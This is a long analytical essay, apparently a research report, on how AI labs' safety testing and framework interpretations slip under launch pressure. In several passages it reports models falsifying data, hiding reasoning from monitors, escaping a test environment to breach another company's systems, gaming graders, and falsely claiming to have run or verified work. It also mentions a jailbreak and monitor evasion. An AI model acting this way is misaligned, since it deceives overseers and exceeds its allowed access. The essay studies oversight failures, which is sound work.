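In one of Apollo's simulations, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%. Apollo had run GPT-5.6 Sol only 100 times on the same task, which was enough to detect the behavior because Sol falsified data in 36 of those runs. If Apollo had also stopped at 100 runs for Astra, it would have had about an 84% chance of seeing no falsification. Apollo completed the 10,000 runs within a three-day window, with high-throughput access for two of those days, so a short window need not mean few runs. But adding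 runs could not establish whether Astra would behave the same way when it didn't suspect a test.

The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, which they may not be. If a task has 100 versions and the model always solves one of them and never solves the others, its average success rate is still 1%. But a team that picks one version at random and tries it 500 times has a 1% chance of seeing a success, not 99%. A broken tool can similarly make every attempt fail. Teams can reduce the problem by varying the tasks, prompts and tools, and by reading some of the failed attempts, but this again takes people's time.

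Better elicitation raises the success rate of each attempt. If better prompts and tools raise it from 1% to 10%, 20 attempts have an 88% chance of revealing the ability, about the same as 210 attempts at 1%. Better elicitation also brings the test closer to what a determined attacker could do. Attackers can retry too, and at a 1% success rate, 100 attempts give them a 63% chance of at least one success. That is enough to be dangerous if they can tell which attempt worked and failed attempts do little to set them back.

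### When a short window is enough

A lab can avoid much of the rush by testing a recent checkpoint. If the results fall far below the threshold and the model changes little afterward, several weeks of testing that checkpoint may well be more useful than three rushed days with the final version. The lab should still briefly retest the final model.

Testing an early checkpoint works badly if later training affects what the evaluation measures. Astra was much better than earlier models at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, an ability that could help a model hide misbehaviour from a monitor. OpenAI found that this ability grew especially during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts. Testers given a checkpoint from early in that training would have found Astra easier to monitor than it turned out to be.

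OpenAI's point about automation also holds for some tests. Before releasing Astra, it replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its staff's past work, with the new model taking the next turn, and used an automated monitor to look for misbehaviour. The monitor raised 34 serious flags, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. People could not have read that many transcripts in a few days. But automation saves time only on work that a machine can do as well as people can, and someone still has to check that the monitor is flagging the right things.

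A long testing window does not guarantee a good evaluation. A team can spend months on tests that are too easy or that the model has learned to recognize, while a short, skilful effort can find a serious problem. Before the release of GPT-5.5, UK AISI found a universal jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards against dangerous cybersecurity requests, in only six hours of expert red-teaming, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

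A short test can find a flaw more easily than it can show that none remain. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, and that its own outside red-teamers had confirmed that the final safeguards blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. AISI could not verify this itself. A lab that changes its safeguards in response to a test needs a second window to test the change, and that window falls even closer to the launch.

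Some problems take time to appear. The forum writer annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, gives the examples of large groups of agents, models with memory and long-running tasks. If a task takes a model three days, a three-day window leaves no time to change the setup and try again, however many copies the lab runs at once. Other questions need more than extra days before a release. METR worries that future models could learn to hide misbehaviour from monitoring systems instead of giving it up, and says that outsiders can't check for this in a traditional pre-release evaluation because they would need deep access to a lab's internal systems.

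## How prescribed steps are replaced by easier ones

People who can't complete a prescribed step in time often do something easier instead. The most detailed measurements of this habit come from hospitals, where nurses scan barcodes before giving patients drugs.

### Wristbands on the doorframe

Hospitals use barcode systems to check that each patient gets the right drug and dose, by the right route and at the right time. The nurse scans the drug's package and then the patient's wristband. If something doesn't match the order, the system raises an alert, and the nurse must correct the mistake or override the alert and give a reason.

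Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, studied how five US hospitals used barcode systems for giving medication between 2003 and 2006. Shortcuts that might lead to errors are a sensitive subject, so the researchers combined five methods. They watched nurses at work, interviewed staff and managers, joined staff meetings and took part in one hospital's formal analysis of how its medication process could fail. They also examined a month of override logs from four hospitals, covering more than 300,000 doses.

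The study found 15 types of workaround among hospital staff. In seven, staff left out a step, such as scanning the patient, and in one they recorded a dose before the patient had taken it. In the other seven, staff changed or added a step without authorization. Some nurses scanned spare copies of patients' wristbands that they kept on carts, doorframes or their own sleeves.

The researchers traced these workarounds to 31 probable causes, few of which had much to do with carelessness. Batteries died, labels reminding staff to scan the barcode sometimes covered it, patients chewed their wristbands, and some computer carts were too big for the rooms.

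Nurses overrode alerts for 4.2% of the patients and 10.3% of the drugs they charted. These figures count recorded deviations, not all workarounds. In more than three-quarters of the drug overrides, the nurse reported only that the barcode would not scan. The override rates miss some of the workarounds that do most to defeat the system. For example, a nurse who scans a copied wristband on a cart gets no alert, and the log shows a bedside check that never took place. An evaluation team has the same problem when it runs a weaker test and the score looks like any other.

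Koppel and colleagues did not measure harm to patients, so they could not say which workarounds were dangerous. They thought some might be beneficial, and a nurse may have good reason to give an urgent drug without scanning it. They may also have missed shortcuts that the hospitals had accepted as best practice. The barcode systems did help. Over one year at four of the hospitals, staff apparently changed the drug or the patient after 23,828 alerts.

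The researchers doubted that more rules would reduce workarounds and advised hospitals to make the policy easier to follow than to work around. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, a later review of qualitative studies, again found missing or unusable barcodes, interruptions and a poor fit with clinical work.

### Why the linen runs out again

A workaround also hides the obstacle from the people who could remove it. For *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures*, Tucker and Edmondson (2003) watched 26 nurses at nine hospitals for 239 hours and recorded 194 failures. Errors accounted for 28, and in the other 166 an obstacle such as a missing drug or broken equipment kept a nurse from doing a task.

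The nurses dealt with 93% of these obstacles by doing only what let them continue caring for the patient. Only 7% of their responses also addressed the cause, even though the researchers counted any attempt to draw attention to it. One nurse on a night shift ran out of clean linen and took several sets from another unit's supply. Her patients got clean beds, but the other unit now had less linen, and she had done nothing to prevent the next shortage.

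The nurses worked hard. Eight of the nine hospitals had reputations for excellent nursing, and nine of the ten nurses the researchers followed for a whole shift stayed late without pay, by 45 minutes on average. Tucker and Edmondson blamed three things that hospitals usually regard as strengths. Hospitals valued nurses who solved problems alone, staffed their units so efficiently that nobody had time to look for causes, and gave nurses so much independence that managers were seldom around to take up a problem with another department. Many nurses also found it satisfying to get past an obstacle without help.

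Tucker and Edmondson advised managers to spend time on the wards, make it safe to report problems, and act on the reports, but they did not test this advice.

An engineer whose grading script breaks two days before a launch is in a similar position to the nurse without linen. A quick patch gets the results out but leaves the next team with the same fragile script. The engineer has one advantage because software usually has a change history that someone can review after the launch.

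### Anthropic's four lapses

The four lapses that Anthropic disclosed in October 2024 had quite different effects on its evidence.

After the round of evaluations finished three days late, Anthropic clarified how to measure the three-month interval between evaluations and extended it to six months to avoid rushed work. The delay was probably an improvement, because three days out of ninety hardly matter unless a model's abilities are changing very fast, and Anthropic said its teams had used the time to refine their elicitation. The extension is harder to judge because it is so much longer than the delay that prompted it.

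Staff also replaced the placeholder autonomy tasks, although the policy could be read as requiring Anthropic to amend its text first. The company believed the new tasks were a stronger test of whether the model could do work that takes an expert two to eight hours. It removed the ambiguity from the policy and said it would try to clarify other ambiguities in advance. Of the four changes, this is the most likely to have been an improvement, because the placeholder tasks were meant to be replaced. The change made it harder to compare results with earlier ones, which Anthropic could have partly avoided by running both sets of tasks on the same model.

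The missing elicitation techniques weakened the evaluation, because leaving them out tends to make a model look less capable and therefore safer to release. Anthropic counted the omission as falling short of its policy, though its review does not quote the rule or explain why staff left the techniques out. The company said the risk of seriously underestimating the model was low, and that it had begun to track such gaps systematically.

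The last lapse concerned the policy's safety margin, the 6x scaling buffer, which was meant to show that even a model scaled up sixfold would stay below the threshold. In the domain without suitable tests, staff relied on observations and rough predictions. Anthropic explained that nobody could yet predict the margin with confidence. It considered the risk minimal while capabilities grew fairly smoothly with scale, and it noted the limitation in the new policy. Admitting this was better than inventing a measurement, but it did not improve the evidence. A rough prediction is less likely than a measurement to show that the margin is too small.

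Anthropic reported these lapses and looked for their causes, which is more than most of the nurses had done about missing supplies. But in three of the four cases, its remedy included changing the policy. In the fourth, the missing techniques, it promised only to change what staff do.

### Sixteen employees and a threshold

By February 2026, Anthropic's tests for its AI R&D-4 threshold were no longer difficult enough. A model crosses this threshold if it can fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely for the company. To rule this out, Anthropic had built a suite of automated research tasks and set score limits in advance, but Claude Opus 4.6 roughly reached those limits. On one task, making code run faster, it achieved a 427-fold speedup with experimental tools. The limit was 300-fold, which Anthropic equated with 40 hours of expert work.

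Low scores on short, well-defined tasks would have been good evidence that Opus 4.6 couldn't do a researcher's job, but Anthropic no longer had low scores, and high scores did not prove that the model could do the job. Anthropic relied mainly on its staff's impressions of the model and on a survey of 16 technical employees, which it had also listed among its evaluations for this threshold.

In the survey, Anthropic asked 16 people whether, after three months of work on the tools around it, the model would more likely than not be able to replace an entry-level researcher. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do it. Several of these five had given other answers that seemed to contradict their view, so Anthropic contacted all five. It reported that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic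 on reflection. The final count of people who answered yes was 0 of 16.

In some ways this was better evidence than the automated tasks. The respondents knew what a researcher's job involves, and they described weaknesses that short tests don't reveal, such as trouble managing a week-long task or revising a plan when new information came in. Asking about the next three months added some caution. Anthropic had also deliberately included people other than its heaviest users, whose work may be unusually easy to automate.

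But the survey was a much easier test to pass. Anthropic had not set a number of yes answers that would count against the model. It said only that it would broadly expect many, across most or all fields, if the model had crossed the threshold. It also described no follow-up with the 11 people who said no, though some of them may have misunderstood the question too. The follow-up it did describe could therefore lower the count of yes answers but not raise it. All 16 people surveyed worked for Anthropic, which wanted to release the model.

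Even if the 16 had been a random sample, a result of 0 would be compatible with up to about 17% of the technical staff thinking otherwise. A bigger weakness than the small sample is probably that colleagues who use the same model with the same tools may all make the same mistake, and surveying 160 of them wouldn't correct it.

Anthropic was open about much of this. It called the case for ruling out the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model" and expected that models in the near future could cross it. To make up for the uncertainty, it prepared a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. Above the threshold, the policy required two safeguards: a report of this kind and a security standard, which was already in place. The best argument for accepting the survey is that even if the 16 employees were wrong, Anthropic had still taken most of these precautions, although it released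 the report only after the launch.

### A model that repairs its own tests

Anthropic's staff used Opus 4.6 to fix the software for its own evaluations and to analyse the results. A model with harmful goals could in principle use this access to tamper with its own tests.

Anthropic did not think this had been a significant risk. It believed that its current training methods were unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent goals of its own, and it had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. This is only partly reassuring, because some of the tests that found no evidence may have been ones the model had helped to repair. Anthropic also had other sources, including tests by the UK's AI Security Institute and reports from staff who had tried the model in their work.

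An honest mistake seems more likely than sabotage. Anthropic warned that teams on short timelines may accept code changes they don't fully understand. Suppose a test keeps crashing, and the model fixes it by making the grader count every crash as a failed attempt. The test now finishes, but the score is too low. Because the result looks normal, a tired engineer has little reason to question it.

Help from a model can also make an evaluation more reliable. In the same round, Anthropic tried using Claude to compare results across models. The comparison revealed grading failures and showed that Opus 4.6 had repeatedly broken the rules of a coding task. Staff had found the same problem in the previous model only by reading transcripts themselves. So the greater danger is accepting the model's repairs without checking them. One easy check is to rerun an older model after each repair and investigate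 if its score changes.

### What later releases did

Anthropic repeated the survey for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 with 18 people. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools. Anthropic didn't follow up with the respondents, but it suspected that doing so would lower these numbers, as it had for Opus 4.6.

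Five of 18 respondents answered yes for Mythos Preview, close to the original 5 of 16 for Opus 4.6, although Mythos Preview was the more capable model. With so few respondents, the similarity could be chance, but it suggests that the survey was not a sensitive measure.

By then the survey mattered less, because Anthropic had rewritten its policy in February. The threshold now concerned whether a model could replace all of the company's researchers and engineers or dramatically accelerate AI progress. Anthropic acknowledged that its automated tasks no longer provided evidence that a model fell short of this. Its main reason for concluding that Mythos Preview had not reached the threshold was a qualitative judgement by the Responsible Scaling Officer, based on conversations with employees and observations of their work. Anthropic called this an informed decision but conceded that its basis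 was difficult to show to outsiders. It did publish examples of the model's failures, including one in which Mythos Preview ran about 160 further experiments, mostly repeating identical code to try to get a favourable measurement by chance.

For Claude Opus 4.8 in May, Anthropic ran no new survey and stopped reporting the automated tasks. It carried over its conclusion from Mythos Preview because Opus 4.8 scored lower on an index of capabilities. Anthropic calculated that index from 11 evaluations, instead of the 25 it used for earlier launches. This reasoning is sound if the newer model is weaker in the ways that matter, but any mistake in the judgement about Mythos Preview also carries over. Google similarly relied on a predecessor's tests for its Gemini Deep Think model.

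METR, an outside evaluator, then took on part of the work. It tested Claude Mythos 5 before the model's release in June, and Anthropic said the results were consistent with its own conclusion. For Mythos 5.1 in September, Anthropic again had results from METR's tests, along with examples of the model's shortcomings and internal measures of how much it was speeding up research. Neither system card has a section on a staff survey. The newer evidence is clearly better than the answers of 16 employees, because METR doesn't depend on the launch in the same way and measures of acceleration address the threshold more directly.

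It is harder to tell how much Anthropic still lets a model repair its own tests. The Opus 4.6 system card had a section on evaluation integrity under time pressure, but the cards for Opus 4.8, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 do not. The practice probably continued in some form, because one of Anthropic's examples of how staff used Mythos 5 describes the model strengthening an evaluation pipeline from a single prompt.

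There is also more reason to check a model's repairs to an evaluation. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8 told a user it was monitoring several code changes when nothing was running, and that it claimed to have verified a fact that turned out to be false. If a model did this while fixing an evaluation, staff could believe the repair had been tested when it hadn't.

Anthropic does check some of this work. While testing Mythos Preview, it found a bug that had limited how much text some models could handle at once. It reran the tests for Opus 4.6 and updated the scores, but its conclusion didn't change. Mythos Preview also cheated in two new ways, one of which was training on the data the grader used to score it. Staff excluded the runs that failed validation and reviewed every top-scoring run themselves.

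### What each substitution loses

When staff replace a prescribed step with an easier one, they may change what they test, how they test it, what standard of evidence they apply or who judges the result. Each kind of change tends to lose different information.

| What changes | Examples | What staff can no longer tell |
|---|---|---|
| Object tested | A copied wristband on a cart; an older checkpoint; a predecessor's results | Whether the real object differs from its stand-in |
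| Method | One attempt instead of the best of several; a survey instead of automated tasks | How the result compares with earlier ones, or how much the model can do at its best |
| Evidence standard | A rough prediction instead of a measured margin; a survey with no preset limit | Which result would have counted against release |
| Person judging | A second nurse who confirms a dose without looking; a model that repairs its own tests | Whether an independent person would have found a mistake |

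One decision can change several parts of a protocol at once. With the Opus 4.6 survey, Anthropic changed its method, dropped a preset limit and replaced automated grading with employees' opinions.

When a lab changes which checkpoint it tests or which method it uses, it can often recover what it loses by briefly testing both checkpoints or running the old and new methods side by side for one round. A missing standard is much harder to replace once the results are in, because everyone then knows which standard would allow the release.

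## How disputed readings of a rule let a release proceed

A lab can run every prescribed test, keep every threshold and still release a model that its rules may not have allowed, if staff decide what an unclear rule means just before the launch. Often the rule contains a term that nobody defined because no earlier model had made the definition matter. When a model does, employees of the company that wants to launch it choose between a reading that requires the lab to add a safeguard, run more tests or publish a report and one that lets the release go ahead.

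The people interpreting a rule needn't be dishonest. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's policy, as writing that its earlier versions had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls as a result. The same pressure can affect how people interpret a rule, which is harder to detect because the lab's records will show that staff followed the rule as the lab understood it.

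Gallagher's article presents the findings of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies and made some of the accusations below.

### OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists its cybersecurity rules in a table with columns for capability level, associated risk, and safeguards. One safeguard for a model at the "High" level is protection against misalignment when OpenAI uses the model internally on a large scale. Misalignment here means the model itself deceiving, sabotaging or escaping control, rather than a person misusing it. The safeguards column adds no further condition, but in the risk column, OpenAI writes that a model at this level could undermine its controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to take a long series of actions without human direction.

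On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex with safeguards against misuse. It was the first model the company treated as High for cybersecurity. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI said it had "recently realized" that its framework was ambiguous and could seem to require misalignment safeguards for any model rated High for cybersecurity. The company said it had meant to require them only if the model also had long-range autonomy, and that it had no evidence GPT-5.3-Codex did.

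The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had skipped a required safeguard and so might have broken SB 53, the California law that holds large developers to their published frameworks. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the rule "doesn't look ambiguous to me" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said that proxy tests had shown no long-range autonomy and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

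The critics' reading of the safeguards column is more natural, but the framework's text gives some support to OpenAI's. In it, OpenAI calls the column's entries "guidelines" and instructs staff to choose safeguards by first working out how the harm could come about. The only misalignment risk listed for a High cybersecurity rating involves long-range autonomy.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside reader's post from April 2025, also called the framework unclear. Although the post was harsh about OpenAI in general, it said only that a High cybersecurity rating would "probably" trigger misalignment safeguards, and it suggested that long-range autonomy might be the crucial trigger. So OpenAI did not invent the ambiguity to release GPT-5.3-Codex, but it had ten months before the launch to remove it.

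OpenAI's evidence about autonomy is a weaker part of its case than its reading of the rule. It admitted that it had no robust test or threshold for long-range autonomy and had relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of tasks on a computer's command line. Other results in the system card point in both directions:

- The model completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with 8 for its predecessor, which OpenAI said suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".
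- US government testers saw it still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours.
- Irregular, an outside security lab, found that it solved none of the challenges in a separate test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks.
- Apollo Research found that it was better at sabotage than earlier models, though only in short, simulated tasks, and warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments based mainly on what a model can't do.

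OpenAI also used different standards of proof for the two halves of its rule. It treated the model as High for cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out. For autonomy, it concluded from the lack of evidence that the safeguards did not apply. If it had used the cybersecurity standard for both, it probably could not have ruled out long-range autonomy, and then even its own reading of the rule would have required the safeguards.

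The release might have gone ahead even under the stricter reading. Under the framework, a safeguards report sets out how OpenAI will control a risk, and one argument staff can make in it is that the model lacks autonomy. OpenAI could have made that argument in a report, estimated the remaining risk and submitted the report for review, but under its own reading it did not have to. It monitored the behavior of its staff's coding agents only after the fact, and conceded that this monitoring would not have been adequate for such a report.

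In February 2026, the California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. OpenAI said it would state its intended meaning more clearly in future versions of the framework. Its staff's reading would be easier to trust if they had noticed the ambiguity before they knew how the model would be rated, but the system card does not include that information.

### Whether OpenAI's models had reached "Critical"

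In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. This led to a dispute about "Critical", the level above High. Under the framework, OpenAI must halt further development at that level until it has specified good enough safeguards.

A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on well-defended targets when given only a high-level goal.

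Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said that on a plain reading the models had reached Critical (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*). Calvin thought the unreleased model seemed to meet the criteria. But Johnston also said that the flaws used in the breach may not have covered "all severity levels", and that the threshold might require something more serious, such as control over a computer's operating system.

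That doubt affects only the first way of reaching the threshold. Even without that doubt, a single breach could hardly show that a model can defeat many critical systems, so the critics have a better argument under the second way. Their argument still depends on whether Hugging Face was well defended and whether the attack was novel, and the framework's table doesn't define either term.

OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the classification, but said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would publish a technical report. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had determined on August 7 that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be Critical. It described this determination as separate from the July incident and did not classify the models involved in the breach. In September, OpenAI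 called Astra its first model to meet the Critical threshold, which implies that GPT-5.6 Sol had not met it, and that the unreleased model had not either, unless it was an early version of Astra.

The classification mattered because the framework calls for a halt at the Critical level, whereas OpenAI said it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling". It paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. Some work on Astra continued under stricter security. These were substantial steps, and OpenAI took some of them while still unsure whether Astra had crossed the threshold. Whether they amount to the halt the framework describes is also open to interpretation.

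The breach also revived the February dispute. Johnston argued that a model that had operated alone for a weekend clearly had long-range autonomy, so the misalignment safeguards were now due under OpenAI's own reading. In August, OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered all training and use of models with tools, and extended that monitoring considerably. It did not say whether it considered this the safeguard its framework required.

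### Google's updated Deep Think

For Google and xAI, the public evidence here is the critic's account. As quoted by Gallagher, Google's Frontier Safety Framework commits the company to new evaluations when a model update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On February 12, 2026, Google released an update to Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model. The update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

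The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so that model's evaluations applied. When the group asked again, Google added that it had run further safety evaluations and that these supported the launch. One week after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro and published a separate model card for it. Gallagher inferred that the updated Deep Think had been running on this new model, and that people had therefore used an unannounced model for seven days while Google pointed to tests of its predecessor.

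Google's first answer relied on treating the release as something other than a model update. That reading is possible, but it fits the purpose of the rule poorly, because a mode that gives a model more time to reason can make it more capable without any new training, and people can misuse that capability wherever it came from. The jump in the score does look material, but it comes from comparing a special reasoning mode with an ordinary model. The earlier version of Deep Think would have been a fairer comparison. A large gain on abstract puzzles also does not show how much better a model has become at, say, helping with a cyberattack.

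Google's second answer may settle much of the matter. If its staff ran suitable new tests before launch, Google may have met the commitment in the quoted sentence, which covers running evaluations but does not mention publishing them. Google could answer the remaining questions without defining "material" by stating which model Deep Think was running on, what the further tests covered, and whether Google ran them before or after the launch.

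### xAI's limit on dishonesty

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a full version of its safety framework in August 2025, six months after its own deadline. Gallagher reports that it contained an unusually clear rule: if a model lied more than 50% of the time on a benchmark called MASK, xAI could not deploy it. One week later the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%.

xAI's explanation was that it had designed the model for coding, so the limit did not apply. Gallagher replied that the risk of losing control of a model is, if anything, greater when the model acts as an agent, as coding models often do. An exception could still have been reasonable. MASK may be a poor guide to how a coding tool behaves, and xAI could have chosen a different test of honesty for such tools, such as whether a model falsely reports that its code works. But then it should have put the exception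 and the replacement test in the framework, which it had just finished writing.

The 71.9% result was also far above the 50% limit. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone would move a score near 50% up or down by about three percentage points. That could explain a score of 52% from a model whose true rate is just below the limit, but not a score of 71.9%. xAI later released another model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, which Gallagher reports at 49%. That score is within the limit, although chance could easily have put it on either side.

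Gradual drift is an unlikely explanation because a week is too short for it. The people preparing the model may not have known about the new limit, or they may have known and decided to make an exception. It would help to know whether anyone at xAI had proposed the exception for coding models before seeing the score.

### Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview

The Anthropic dispute concerns when the company had to publish its analysis of a model's risks. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on February 24. It says that when Anthropic publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than those in its latest Risk Report, it will publish a discussion of how the new model changes the report's analysis. The policy doesn't define "publicly deploy".

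Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally on the day the new policy took effect. On April 7 it announced the model and published the risk analysis, but it gave access only to a group of launch partners and about 40 other organizations. The launch partners appear to have had the model for some weeks already.

Outside readers disagreed about what "publicly" meant in this rule. If it means that any member of the public can use the model, then Anthropic never publicly deployed Mythos Preview and the rule did not require it to publish anything. If it means access for anyone outside the company, the duty to publish arose when the first partners received the model, and Anthropic published weeks late. Anthropic's own documents made the first reading harder to defend. In them, Anthropic cited this rule to explain why it had published the analysis, which suggests that it counted the April release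 as public. To count that release but not the earlier one, Anthropic would need some reason to treat the 40 organizations differently from the launch partners. Alternatively, staff may have planned a general release and left the reference in place when the plan changed.

A second rule covers models that Anthropic uses only internally. If the company determines that such a model could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models, it must publish a discussion within 30 days. Anthropic judged one kind of risk from Mythos Preview to be very low, but higher than for earlier models. It is unclear whether that counts as "significant". The 30 days begin when Anthropic makes the determination, and the policy sets no deadline for making it. Publication on April 7 would have been on time for any determination made on or after March 8, even though staff had been using the model since February.

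Anthropic's later changelogs do not mention this complaint. Under the policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who also approves deployments, decides how to interpret its text.

Anthropic revised the relevant section in version 3.3, on May 26, saying it had refined its approach to updates on individual models. The wording in version 3.4, from July, probably dates from that revision, since Anthropic listed no further change to it. The text is clearer in some ways. Under it, Anthropic now compares a new model with every model whose relevant risks it has publicly analysed, in a Risk Report, a system card or elsewhere. For internal models, the new wording covers risks from misalignment and automated research but no longer those from chemical and biological weapons.

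The revision left both disputed points unresolved. "Publicly deploy" still has no definition, and Anthropic still has no deadline for deciding whether an internal model poses significant new risks. Another early release to selected partners would raise the same questions.

### Ambiguity or departure

xAI's release looks most like a plain departure from a rule. The rule had a number in it, the score was far above that number, and the exception appeared only afterward, at least on Gallagher's account. If the framework contains an exception for coding models that Gallagher overlooked, the accusation fails.

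The wording at issue in the two Anthropic questions and OpenAI's "Critical" threshold is ambiguous. Careful readers disagreed about it, and in two of these disputes a critic acknowledged that the text was uncertain. In the February case, OpenAI's reading was possible, but its evidence about autonomy was thin. The Google dispute depends more on undisclosed facts than on wording.

The stakes also differed, and a defensible reading of an important rule can matter more than a clear breach of a minor one. Anthropic's partners had a powerful model for some weeks without a published risk analysis, though Anthropic may have briefed them privately. OpenAI had no safeguards report on whether a model with strong hacking skills could act against the company.

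In all four releases, the lab's reading allowed the launch to go ahead. Critics noticed these cases because the readings were lenient, and a lab that reads a rule strictly and delays a model may never tell anyone. OpenAI's decision to treat GPT-5.3-Codex as High without firm proof was a strict reading, and it attracted much less criticism. The four cases therefore show that lenient readings happen under launch pressure, but not how often.

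### Settling the meaning before the results

Each lab could have answered the main questions before it knew how its model would score:

- **OpenAI:** Does a High cybersecurity rating alone require misalignment safeguards? If not, what result on which test would show long-range autonomy?
- **Google:** Does a new reasoning mode count as a model update, and how large a gain is material?
- **xAI:** Does the MASK limit apply to coding models, and if not, which test replaces it?
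- **Anthropic:** Does access for selected customers count as public deployment, and how soon must staff decide whether an internal model poses significant new risks?

If OpenAI had chosen the stricter interpretation in April 2025, its staff would have had ten months to prepare the safeguards, and the requirement might not have delayed GPT-5.3-Codex. If it had chosen the more lenient one then, critics could have objected before a launch depended on it, and readers in February would have had less reason to suspect that the model had influenced the choice. For Google and Anthropic, the stricter interpretation would probably have required only a round of new tests or publishing a report some weeks earlier.

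No lab can foresee every dispute, and trying to would make its framework long and full of exceptions. A default rule would cover the disputes it didn't foresee. For example, a lab could promise to follow the stricter reading of any unclear term until it publishes a different one. OpenAI already treats uncertain cybersecurity results similarly. A badly worded rule might then hold up a harmless model, but the lab could avoid that by fixing the wording early.

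A clarification also has to come early enough. In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic described a threshold for automated research as the point where a model could compress two years of AI progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the overall rate of progress or only researchers' productivity. On April 2, Anthropic said it meant the overall rate, which is probably harder to reach, because doubling researchers' output does not necessarily double progress. It said the change did not significantly alter the policy, and it may well have been stating what it had always intended. But by then its staff had been using Mythos Preview for more than five weeks, and the model's announcement was five days away. Anthropic did not say in its notes on the change how the model would have fared under the other reading.

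## When the written standard is changed to match practice

A lab whose practice has moved away from its protocol can bring its staff back to the rule or rewrite the rule. Rewriting is sometimes right, because rules written in 2023 for models that nobody had yet built were bound to be wrong in places, and the lab can correct them using what it has since learned. But rewriting can also make drift official. Staff stop meeting a requirement, nothing bad happens, and somebody deletes the requirement. An auditor who then compares practice with the protocol will find no discrepancy.

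Labs expect to revise their frameworks, and both OpenAI and Anthropic call their own a "living document". A revision alone is therefore weak evidence of drift. What the lab changed and what it was about to release matter more.

### Insiders and Claude Opus 4

Anthropic used to sort its safeguards into tiers called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-3 was for models that could substantially help someone obtain or use weapons such as biological ones. It included a security standard meant to prevent theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

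On May 14, 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote to its ASL-3 security standard. The footnote had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats the standard covered, roughly meaning very capable employees whom a government had recruited or coerced. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic called this a minor revision. About a week later, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under ASL-3.

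The change may have been sensible. Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's later rewrite of the policy, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) that there was confusion about the standard. Some people thought Anthropic wanted to stop even technically sophisticated employees with authorized access from stealing the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time the company had. Others thought it was aiming lower. The amendment made the lower aim the standard. In the note on its website, Anthropic described the new scope but did not say whether its security would have met the old one.

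The same launch exposed an older change. In 2023 Anthropic had promised to define ASL-4, the next tier, by the time it reached ASL-3. In *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2025) pointed out that Anthropic had released Opus 4 without doing so. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the tiers worked. It later added that the current policy defined capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely answered that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests to show that a model was approaching ASL-4, and that these were still missing. Anthropic's main list of policy versions did not mention the dropped promise, but a marked-up copy linked from the same page did.

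Lovely asked what a commitment means if a company can withdraw it without public scrutiny. Anthropic objected that it had a defined process for changes. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The board's vote is a real check, but the two officials who propose changes to the rules also decided, under that version, whether a model had met them.

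### What a competitor's release permits

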